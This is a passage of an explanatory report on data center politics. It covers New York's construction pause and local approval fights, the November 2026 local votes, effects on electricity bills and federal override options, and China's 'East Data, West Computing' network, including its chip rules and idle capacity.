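A day later, Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" and told New York to reverse it immediately (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). He described data centers as "LIQUID GOLD". Hochul replied within hours that New Yorkers deserved more than scraps, and left the order in place.

In September Hochul announced further rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting for data center developers and operators, according to Hallum's *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (2026). Her earlier order had also given the state's economic development agency until September 12 to write a model agreement between developers and host communities. The agency's outline recommends that a developer contribute $1 million per megawatt for uses such as roads, schools and childcare,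 according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). The law firm notes that this is far more than host communities usually get. It is still less than a third of the $3.4 million per megawatt that a typical state gives up in tax incentives in the Carnegie model.

Voters re-elected Hochul in November. The legislature's bill had not yet reached her on December 2, when supporters rallied for it, according to Dalban's (2026) *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*. Environmental groups want her to sign it by the end of the year. NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026), a campaign page, stresses that the bill would also make utilities treat large data centers as a separate class of customer.

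The order has held up a $1.5 billion, nine-building campus in Niagara Falls. The developer, Niagara Falls Redevelopment, says the campus would run on local hydropower, pay its own electricity costs and make no noise neighbors could hear. In a sharply critical article, *Hochul's Permit Freeze Puts $1.5B Niagara Falls AI Campus on Hold*, Parlato (2026) argues that the state could test these claims without freezing every project. This criticism is fair, because the order has no faster route for a developer who can show that other customers will be protected. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium in April because it lacked an exemption for one project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

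### How a local approval works

The order does not change the local approval process, where most residents first learn of a data center proposal. The details vary by state, but a large project in New York usually goes through five steps.

1. The developer finds land near a strong power line and secures an option to buy it. It often talks privately with local economic development officials at this stage.
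2. A town or planning board decides whether the zoning allows a data center and reviews the site plan.
3. One public body, the "lead agency", runs the environmental review on behalf of the others.
4. An industrial development agency, a public body that promotes local business, holds a hearing on tax breaks and votes on them.
5. The developer gets state permits and a contract with the utility. The governor's order interrupts the process here.

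A 500 MW project at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County, shows how these roles can overlap. The county's development agency is building the park. It also leads the environmental review and votes on the tax breaks, and would earn $76 million to $126 million in fees if it approved the project, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has ‘conflict of interest’ in data center* (2026). A spokesman replied that any lead agency, including the state, would benefit from the project.

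The agency had approved a smaller version in 2025, with $472 million in tax breaks. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose territory borders the park, sued over the environmental review, and the developer, Stream, dropped that plan. Stream proposed a 60 percent larger version in December. The Nation asked the DEC to take over the review. The DEC declined in January 2026, although it found that earlier studies of the park did not seem to have adequately addressed data centers. It also asked how a project with 120 jobs on more than a fifth of the site would help the park reach its goal of 9,000 jobs.

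The Town of Alabama's *Findings Statement Project Evaluation Form* (2026), a draft from May, checks the project against a general 2012 study of the park and findings the town amended in 2017. This is legal and saves time, but the study predates the proposal.

At least 300 people came to a public hearing in March that lasted until 12:30 a.m., and all but two speakers opposed the project, according to *April 8 Update and Call to Action* by NY Renews, which also opposes it. In a letter published by Orleans Hub, *GCEDC buries essential information in report about data center at STAMP* (2026), another opponent complained that the agency had posted a 480-page soil report weeks after the comment period closed.

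Even the size of the subsidy is unclear. Stream would pay the county, town and school district $285 million over 30 years and receive $744 million in tax incentives, according to Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County*. NY Renews put the request at $1.46 billion by the time of the hearing. With 120 jobs, the incentives would be $6.2 million per job using the lower figure and $12.2 million using the higher one. The state's recommended contribution would be $500 million for a project this large.

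Stream has not given up despite the pause. The hydrogen company Plug Power said it would go ahead with the $142 million sale of land at STAMP to Stream, with a final closing deadline in March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*).

### Non-disclosure agreements and Project Blue

Local governments often sign non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret, with a data center's developer or future tenant before holding any public meeting. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, sent records requests to Virginia localities in 2025 and found these agreements in 25 of 31 places with existing or proposed data centers.

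The agreements behind Project Blue, a plan for up to ten data centers on 290 acres near Tucson, Arizona, later became public. Pima County's procurement director, who was not an elected official, signed the first for the county in 2023, for the benefit of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The county promised to keep confidential information, including the company's name and the existence of their discussions, secret for five years or until the project was finished, whichever came first.

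Arizona's public records law still applied, but the agreement weakened it. If someone requested the information, the county had to give Amazon ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block the release. The Arizona Daily Star found through a records request that the county had signed a second agreement in June 2024 with IPI Management, a Delaware company. It covered cost, property and performance data, drawings, specifications and much else.

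The public learned almost nothing about Project Blue until late spring 2025. On June 17 the county's Board of Supervisors approved the project. The county then mistakenly released a memo that named Amazon to AZ Luminaria, a local news site. In July Tucson officials published some figures for water and energy use. On August 6 the City Council voted unanimously against annexing the land, a step the project needed to get city water.

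The secrecy hurt the developer, Beale Infrastructure, as well as the residents, because it helped bring about the council's vote, according to the Star. Beale went ahead with buying the land and switched to air cooling, which needs much less water. In September the supervisors voted 4–1 to require the county to publish all details of a project, including the end user, 90 days before a vote on it. Two of the four who voted yes had supported Project Blue, including Matt Heinz, who said of the five-year agreement that "it can't happen again".

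Developers have several reasons for secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they hear that Amazon is buying, and rivals can learn where a company plans to expand. A developer may also have agreed not to name its customers. At a town hall in Gibraltar, Michigan, Jason Green of the developer Raeden told residents that he had such agreements and that his customers were companies they all knew, according to the City of Gibraltar's *Townhall Transcript* (2026). Companies also cite the security of their sites.

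The price argument is strong until the developer has an option on the land. Secrecy also does little to protect a campus that anyone can find on a satellite image. None of these reasons justifies hiding a project's expected water and power use from the people who will vote on it, and a county can publish those figures without naming the customer.

Florida's SB 484, as introduced for the 2026 session, barred public agencies from signing agreements that hide data center plans, and Wisconsin legislators proposed a similar ban. New York's bill requires disclosure to residents before the hearing, which would matter more than a ban if officials began promising secrecy orally instead of in contracts.

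### Polls, stalled projects and the November votes

American voters were almost evenly divided over living near a data center in August 2025. In a survey of about 3,700 registered voters for the news site Heatmap, 44 percent said they would support one nearby and 42 percent said they would oppose it.

Local opposition was already affecting projects. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous year. The count relies largely on news reports and announced project values, so a few very large campuses can dominate it. Delayed projects may also still go ahead.

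The clearest evidence came on November 3, 2026, when communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures:

- five full bans, in California, Florida and Ohio
- twelve partial bans, some of which apply only to large data centers
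- three six-month moratoriums in Maine
- two measures that require voters to approve certain projects, one of them in Grove City, Ohio, for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day
- two zoning measures, two non-binding statements of opposition, and one requirement for financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks.

Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Four of these would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception to this opposition was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement for certain developments.

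Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77 percent of voters overall rejected data center development. That percentage can't be applied to all Americans, because people rarely collect signatures against a project they welcome, so the towns that voted were mostly ones that already had a dispute. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and nine of the 40 restrictive results were on non-binding questions. But voters had also taken the restrictive side in all six local votes held earlier in the year. There is little evidence in this record that companies can win over a town once residents have heard both sides.

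State governments have been more cautious. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in 2026, and that more than 300 bills related to data centers. No governor has signed a statewide moratorium bill.

Other states are trying to set terms for construction. New Jersey passed a law in July that creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a release from environmental campaigners. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed in February to reserve state help for developers who supply or pay for their own power, hire locally and deal openly with residents. Pennsylvania towns have less freedom to refuse data centers, because state courts require local zoning to leave room for every lawful kind of land use. Maryland passed a law in 2025 that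 requires utilities to write separate terms for their largest customers, and one of its counties adopted a two-year moratorium this July, Inside Climate News reported.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Electricity bills were among the most common complaints organizers heard before the November votes. A new data center can raise or lower everyone else's bills, depending on how much regulators decide each group of customers pays toward the grid.

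Suppose 500,000 households pay $600 million a year for their local grid, or $1,200 each. The utility then spends $1 billion on upgrades to serve a new 500 MW data center. With interest, the upgrades add $100 million a year to the utility's costs.

| Data center pays per year | Households pay together | Each household pays | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $550 million | $1,100 | $100 less |
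| $100 million | $600 million | $1,200 | none |
| $40 million | $660 million | $1,320 | $120 more |
| nothing, because it closed early | $700 million | $1,400 | $200 more |

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less over the previous five years in states where demand was growing fast, because more customers shared the fixed costs. This is the industry's best argument about bills, but it depends on spare capacity in the grid, which a campus of several hundred megawatts can use up at once.

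Demand can also raise the price of power itself. In many regions, grid operators hold auctions to pay power plants to be available at peak times, and every buyer pays the resulting price. If the households above need 2,000 MW at peak and new demand raises the price by $50 per megawatt per day, they pay an extra $36.5 million a year (2,000 × $50 × 365), or $73 per household, even if the data center pays for every wire it uses. The independent monitor of the grid operator PJM attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the total cost of three recent auctions, to data centers. New York has a separate grid operator and market, but the mechanism is the same.

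The federal government's main response is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed at the White House in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need, to pay for the grid upgrades, and to pay for power they reserve even if they do not use it. If they kept all three promises, the last two rows of the table would no longer apply.

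The pledge is voluntary, as Long and Webb note. It sets no penalty, and a household whose bill rises cannot enforce it in court. It does not cover developers that have not signed, and it cannot prevent a price increase in the years before a company's new power plant opens. State regulators still set the rates that determine who pays.

Those regulators can turn similar promises into binding rules. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new data centers in AEP Ohio's service territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Connection requests there then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop suggests many of the requests were speculative, and New York's 12 GW might shrink in the same way.

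New York is considering comparable rules. Hochul's order directs the Department of Public Service to look at upfront payments from data centers and an insurance pool in case they close early. The state's utility regulator had already opened a separate case on who pays for grid upgrades. The department's staff are due to publish a paper in that case on February 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates New Proceeding* (2026).

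### The national-security argument against local vetoes

A town near a data center bears the noise, the construction and some of the risk to electricity bills, while the whole country shares any gain in national power. Each town may therefore have good reason to refuse a project that most Americans would want somewhere. If enough towns refuse, companies build more slowly or go abroad. The United States handles airports and military bases partly at the federal level because of similar problems.

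Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, told Politico that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Parlato makes the same point about Niagara Falls, arguing that China builds while America debates.

This argument is weak for any single project. The Niagara Falls campus would cost about 0.2 percent of what the biggest US technology companies are spending on compute this year, and its developer could build in another state. Parlato acknowledges that Hochul's order binds only New York. The argument becomes stronger as more states follow. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for the industry, told Long and Webb that its real worry was "the precedent", because developers now have to assume that any state could impose a pause.

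Some opponents want to slow AI itself. A bill in Congress from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause data center construction nationwide. Sanders cites AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children's mental health, as well as "existential threats". Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has also endorsed a national pause. The US lead over China matters much more in this debate than in a dispute about one town's water, because a national pause would leave developers no other state to move to.

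Some supporters of the buildout also suspect that China is encouraging the opposition. Parlato ends his article by asking whether it is, but he names no Chinese account, payment or message, and he writes that neither Hochul nor the protesters take orders from Beijing. China could benefit from a moratorium even if it did nothing to cause one. To show foreign influence, an investigator would have to trace messages to a foreign source and find out how many people saw them. Even if foreign accounts had repeated a complaint about electricity bills, the complaint could still be true.

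### How Washington could override states and towns

Trump could demand that New York lift its pause, but he could not lift it himself, because a president's order cannot cancel a state's permit rules unless Congress or the Constitution has given him that power. The federal government's options all have limits.

| Route | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | replace state or local rules on where data centers may go | needs enough votes; Congress cannot order state officials to issue permits |
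| Conditions on federal money | reward states that allow construction | Congress must authorize clear, related conditions that do not coerce states |
| Lawsuit over interstate commerce | strike down rules that favor a state's own businesses | New York's order treats local and outside developers alike |
| Building on federal land | avoid local zoning | state pollution permits usually still apply |
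| Defense Production Act | put chosen projects first in line for equipment | does not override zoning |

Only an act of Congress could open the whole country to construction, and Republicans are divided on it. Most oppose a moratorium, but Republican Representative Nancy Mace supports a pause in South Carolina. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of those laws. He told them to exempt state laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms.

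States have more power over their towns than Washington does. Since 2020, a New York state office has issued permits for large solar and wind farms, and it can set aside local rules it finds unreasonably burdensome. The state could do the same for data centers once its study is finished. A bill in Georgia would instead stop local governments from approving any data center until December 2028, even if residents want one.

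The law on cell towers offers a compromise. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a town decides where a tower goes, but it cannot ban mobile service altogether. It must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal, which the company can challenge in court. A similar law for data centers would end indefinite moratoriums while keeping the local hearing. It would also need to require the developer to disclose its power use, water use and subsidies before the town's time limit begins. Otherwise, a company could use up the review period while withholding these details under the kind of secrecy that Pima County agreed to.

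## China's national computing network

China's central government chooses the main locations for data centers, and towns have no vote on them. In February 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", a program to send data from crowded eastern cities to be processed in western provinces, which have cheap land, cool weather and plenty of wind and solar power. In April 2026 the Communist Party's leadership named a national computing network as one of six infrastructure priorities, along with water, the power grid, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics.

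China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Officials expect 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) of direct investment in the network from 2026 to 2030. But local governments overbuilt in the program's first years, and the country now has both empty racks and a shortage of advanced AI chips.

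### Hubs, clusters and the six networks

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) explains that East Data, West Computing is China's fourth large transfer of resources between regions. The first three moved water from south to north, and electricity and gas from west to east. The new program has eight regional hubs, which coordinate the work, and ten clusters of data centers.

| Hub | Clusters | Some of the investors |
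|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, China Telecom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Huawei, ByteDance |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Baidu, ByteDance |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Huawei, three state banks |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile |
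| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Tencent, Amazon Web Services |

The first four hubs have large populations and many customers, while the last four mainly offer cheap power. The government has since added three zones for planning computing and electricity together. Construction has also spread beyond the original hubs. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization with paramilitary origins, ran 37 data centers in the far west in 2025 and was building ten more.

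By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI capacity, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this share does not show that computing has moved west. Electricity use is a better sign of where computing is growing. Over three years, data centers' consumption grew by an average of 66.5 percent a year in the Inner Mongolia hub and 33.3 percent in the Beijing hub, according to *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (Huanqiu, 2026).

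Three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own a third of the country's data center capacity. The largest customer is ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies. So although the state plans the network and owns much of it, a few internet companies largely determine whether its capacity is used.

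Computing is the smallest of the four networks with a published investment figure for 2026–2030. Wang Wenzheng (2026), in *“六张网”建设有新进展*, gives more than 6 trillion yuan for water, more than 5 trillion for the power grid and about 5 trillion for pipes. All six networks are also meant to raise domestic demand in a slowing economy. Western China produces more wind and solar power than the grid can deliver, and Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) concludes that Beijing apparently wants data centers to absorb the surplus. They can do that only if their servers are in use, since an idle server uses much less power than a busy one.

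### How a job travels west

If a film studio in Shanghai wants to render a movie in Inner Mongolia, the network is supposed to handle the job in five steps.

1. The studio orders computing through a carrier or an online marketplace, and states its deadline, its budget and the type of chip it needs.
2. A monitoring system shows which data centers have free capacity. One such system, at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, covered about 72 percent of China's AI capacity by June.
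3. Scheduling software picks a site. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a working group on the standards, compares this to a highway: remote surgery uses the emergency lane, while rendering and the training of large models can wait in line.
4. The studio's files travel west over a trunk line. By the end of 2025 China had built 145 trunk cables around the hubs and cut the delay between any two hubs to under 20 milliseconds.
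5. The western data center runs the job and returns the result, and the studio pays for what it used.

Xinhua reports that the national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users, 200 providers and 2,000 products. These figures don't measure how much computing is sold or over what distance.

Moving data over long distances is expensive. Hanso found that in 2025 a private line carrying one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month and made up 75 percent of the total cost of some jobs. Sending a studio's 100 terabytes of footage over such a line would take more than nine days.

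Savings on electricity can cover the rent of the line if the job is big enough. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist by an Australian think tank, puts power at as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour from some western solar projects and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. A job that draws 1 MW, or about 500 chips of the kind used at Abilene, consumes 720,000 kilowatt-hours in a month. Moving it west saves up to 172,800 yuan, which just covers the rent. At the 0.35 yuan that Xinhua reports for green power in Inner Mongolia, the saving is only 57,600 yuan. Cheaper land and cooling help, but at these prices the west suits large training runs much better than the work of small firms with a lot of data.

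The Strategist describes network delay as a second obstacle, since AI inference needs quick responses. This seems overstated for chatbots, which take seconds to write an answer, so a delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters. The issue is important for western China because officials expect inference to make up 85 percent of AI computing by 2030.

Incompatible chips are a harder problem. Software written for Nvidia's GPUs usually does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips without changes, so a scheduler can't simply send a job to whichever center is free. A state research academy acknowledges this problem, along with network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply and demand, in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). A standards committee has released nine technical documents on how the centers should work together.

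### Utilities and self-reliance

Chinese officials mostly describe compute as a utility. According to Hanso, the government has compared it to water in the age of farming and electricity in the age of industry. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, called computing power the productive force of the digital economy era. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for the tools, labor and knowledge a society uses in production, so the phrase gives compute a central place in the Communist Party's economic theory.

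In May, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called computing power "an important indicator of a nation's comprehensive strength", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). This was closer to the American way of talking about computing power. He also wanted Chinese hardware and software to go from "usable" to "highly effective".

None of these statements mentions a rival to beat, whereas the White House's AI Action Plan begins with a race for "global dominance". The difference is partly one of tone, since China's cabinet set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. Guo Liang, an engineer at the state research academy, said in People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) that the new computing targets take account of technological competition and security.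 Whether Beijing and Washington have the same goal is disputed.

The choice of words still has practical effects. People expect a utility to reach everyone at a low price, so Chinese officials talk more about vouchers and access for small companies than about the size of the largest model. Governments also tend to build utilities before there is demand for them. Jiangsu Data Bureau's *江苏省数据基础设施发展报告（2025年）* (2026) quotes a party meeting's call to build new infrastructure "moderately ahead" of demand, which local officials can use to excuse an empty data center. The language of self-reliance helps justify decisions that a purely commercial buyer would reject, such as using slower chips because they are Chinese. Talk of a race serves a similar purpose in the United States.

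### How much computing 2,185 EFLOPS is

China's June total can be converted into Nvidia H100s in three steps.

1. In mid-2025 China had 788 EFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. A rise of 177 percent from there gives 2,183 EFLOPS, so the June figure almost certainly uses 16-bit numbers too.
2. At that precision, one H100 provides 0.00099 EFLOPS.
3. Dividing 2,185 by 0.00099 gives about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

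At the end of 2025 China reported 1,590 EFLOPS, again with 16-bit numbers, according to Huanqiu's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). By the same method, that equals 1.6 million H100s, or a little over 9 percent of the world total of 17.1 million. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate for China is about 10 percent, which supports the official count, though the two counts may include different chips.

The result can mislead because it adds up the maximum speeds of chips that may never work together. 2.2 million H100s in a few large clusters could train models that the same capacity scattered over hundreds of sites could not. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros, and if some operators reported that number, their contribution to the total should be halved. The total also leaves out computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which according to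 Everlyn and colleagues includes hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud companies.

Older Chinese figures are not comparable at all. In September 2024 officials reported 268 EFLOPS, but that was the country's total computing power, measured with 32-bit numbers. Comparing it with 2,185 wrongly suggests an eightfold rise in under two years. Counting all kinds of computing also made China look closer to the United States. A provincial department in Shaanxi put China's share of the world's computing power in 2021 at 27 percent and the United States' share at 31 percent, and expected China to lead by 2025.

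China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). The government's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.9 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 60 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. China would need to grow only 44 percent a year from its 2025 level to reach the target, so its share of world capacity would shrink unless other countries slowed down sharply. Officials may have chosen a target they expect to exceed.

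### The 4 trillion yuan and the $295 billion plan

Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that Jiang Yi, an NDRC spokesperson, announced the larger investment figure on July 31 and said that companies would provide most of the money. The figure is a forecast, not a budget. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes it to unnamed "relevant institutions".

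The smaller figure, 2 trillion yuan or $295 billion, comes from Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on June 9. Its unnamed sources described a plan that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers and connect them by 2028. At least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. The sources stressed that discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The NDRC did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

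A day later, *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), from the Chinese policy research firm Trivium China, pointed out that officials had already projected around 2 trillion yuan over five years at a briefing in January 2025. Trivium is right about the number, but Bloomberg's account went further than the briefing on the funding, the operators and the 80 percent requirement. Others gradually dropped the caveats as they repeated the story, and by July Fortune (2026) was writing that China "is allocating" the money.

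The two sums probably overlap. Bloomberg's figure excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the NDRC's forecast relies on company investment, so the 2 trillion yuan may be the state-led half of the 4 trillion. The accounts of the funding are harder to reconcile, because Bloomberg's sources emphasized government debt and Jiang emphasized companies. Both could be correct if the NDRC counts China Mobile as a company, which it legally is. Including power grid upgrades raises Bloomberg's total to at least 5 trillion yuan, but the separate figure for the grid network may already include much of that increase.

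| Spending | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| State-led plan (Bloomberg) | 2 trillion yuan over five years | about $59 billion |
| Whole computing network (NDRC) | 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | about $118 billion |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together | $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | $80 billion at that rate |
| Largest US technology companies | $670–760 billion in 2026 | the same |

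Even the larger Chinese plan comes to about a sixth of what the American companies are spending this year. The gap in what the money buys is smaller, because labor, components and construction cost less in China. Chinese developers also finish faster, routinely delivering a 100 MW facility in under 12 months according to Everlyn and colleagues, about half the time allowed for the United States in the Carnegie model. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the United States will have 56 GW of data centers at the end of 2026 and that China has over 24 GW, counting servers of every kind.

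The table also suggests that the forecast of 4 trillion yuan is low. Three companies are already spending at two-thirds of the yearly rate it implies, and they do not include ByteDance, the biggest spender.

### The rules on foreign chips

On November 5, 2025, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported that new data centers with any state money had to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people familiar with the guidance. This goes further than the 80 percent in the June plan. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders, according to the copy of the story in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

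If that rule still applies, a state-funded network should be 100 percent Chinese. The lower number may cover other equipment as well as chips, or include older sites that will join the network. It may also allow for shortages. Nobody outside the government can check which explanation is right, because the guidance reached the public only through unnamed sources.

Beijing also pays data center operators to switch to Chinese chips, with subsidies of up to half the power bill for centers that use them. The subsidies make up for the extra electricity these chips need to do the same work. In May, a Chinese security agency approved nine types of domestic AI chip, which opened more sensitive sectors to them.

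### Whether Chinese factories can keep up

The best reason to doubt the 80 percent target is the limited supply of chips and memory. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is using over 93 percent of its capacity. Every approved chip designer wants a share of SMIC's most advanced production line. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor, is also scarce. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025.

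If each of Huawei's chips has four-fifths of an H100's rated speed, the year's output provides roughly 650 EFLOPS. That speed is about right for Huawei's best model of 2025 and too high for the others. China added about 1,400 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026, so Huawei could have supplied less than half of the increase, with the rest coming from smaller Chinese designers and from abroad.

The official target for 2030 is easier. From September's level, China has to add an average of 1,700 EFLOPS a year, and 80 percent of that is 1,360. To supply that share, Chinese companies together would need to make about twice Huawei's 2025 output each year, plus enough to replace chips that wear out. This looks achievable over four years if memory supplies improve.

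One forecast has domestic suppliers meeting only around 76 percent of China's total AI chip demand by 2030. The state-led network could still reach 80 percent Chinese chips by taking them first, but private developers would then have to find more of theirs elsewhere. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) describes restricted access to high-end GPUs as the most critical cost burden for Chinese AI data centers, even though Washington has agreed to license the sale of an older Nvidia chip.

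Chip counts also don't measure how well the chips work. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei hardware but went back to Nvidia's. In July, however, the NDRC announced that China's first cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips had gone into operation. The cluster shows that Chinese companies can build at that scale, but a leading model trained on it would be stronger evidence that it can do what Nvidia clusters can.

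### How the west got empty data centers

Local officials had incentives to build data centers even when there was no demand for them. A large construction project raises a province's economic output, which helps an official's career, and the program let poor provinces present such projects as national strategy. Local officials offered developers subsidies, tax breaks and reduced rents. Shaanxi was not one of the chosen regions but built 22 large data centers in the hope of being added. Hanso writes that struggling property investors also entered the business and that some local officials exploited the system to collect subsidies.

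Building data centers brought rewards before the losses appeared. An industry association in Beijing found that only 34 to 41 percent of racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were in use. Many sites stored data instead of processing it, and Chinese analysts began to joke about "East Data, West Storage".

The most quoted figure is lower, at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. It comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, and is an estimate for the many underused data centers, not a national average. Reuters also found that developers and officials had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

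President Xi Jinping criticized the rush that summer. He asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave before the debts come due. In August an NDRC official promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", as Fortune reported. The restrictions were fairly specific:

- The NDRC began to examine new projects more closely, and to look for minimum use and signed customers.
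- Local governments could no longer fund small computing centers.
- Data centers were to reach at least 60 percent utilization, and cities whose existing centers ran below 50 percent were not to get new large ones.
- Zhongwei started to reward developers only after they had found a customer and installed the equipment.

The last of these is probably the most useful, because it changes what a developer gets paid for and is harder to evade than a utilization threshold.

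### Whether the surplus is gone

Official figures suggest that most of China's computing capacity is in use. The industry ministry put the utilization of computing facilities at 71.4 percent in June 2026. How the ministry measures this matters a great deal, and People's Daily does not explain it.

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that operators should separate three rates: the share of a center's server space that is filled, the share of installed servers that customers rent, and the share of time that rented servers do useful work, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). For example, a center with room for 1,000 servers might have 800 installed and 600 rented, with the rented ones doing useful work half the time.

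| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racked | 800 of 1,000 places | 80% |
| Allocated | 600 of 800 servers | 75% |
| Effectively used | the work of 300 out of 800 servers | about 38% |

A national figure of 71.4 percent could therefore mean that the machines are busy, or that somebody has paid for them but barely uses them. It also combines AI chips with ordinary servers.

Prices are better evidence because customers pay them. The monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose 48 percent, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to brokers' research in CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). The brokers expect demand to keep growing much faster than supply. They have an interest in saying so because they recommend shares in rental companies, but rents would not have risen this much if there were a glut of servers.

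Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that AI agents have used up the advanced capacity, while weaker chips sit partly idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Most of the country's data centers don't contain AI chips. At The Decoder's worldwide rate of power per H100-equivalent, 2.2 million H100-equivalents need about 1.5 GW. Even if Chinese chips used three times as much power, they would account for less than a fifth of the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues count. Chinese companies built many of the data centers without AI chips for smaller customers, before the AI boom.

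Demand in 2026 has absorbed the good AI capacity but left much of the rest unused. Owners of some empty buildings may find new tenants if they can get chips and upgrade the power and cooling. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, still worries about the next round of construction and has compared the rush to build with building highways before there is traffic.

### Who can question the network

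In China, the party leadership sets the goal, state agencies plan the network, and state companies own a large part of it. The state and the party also own the news agency and newspaper that publish most of the figures. Residents can complain to officials and, under Chinese law, sue a government agency, but the party leads the courts too.

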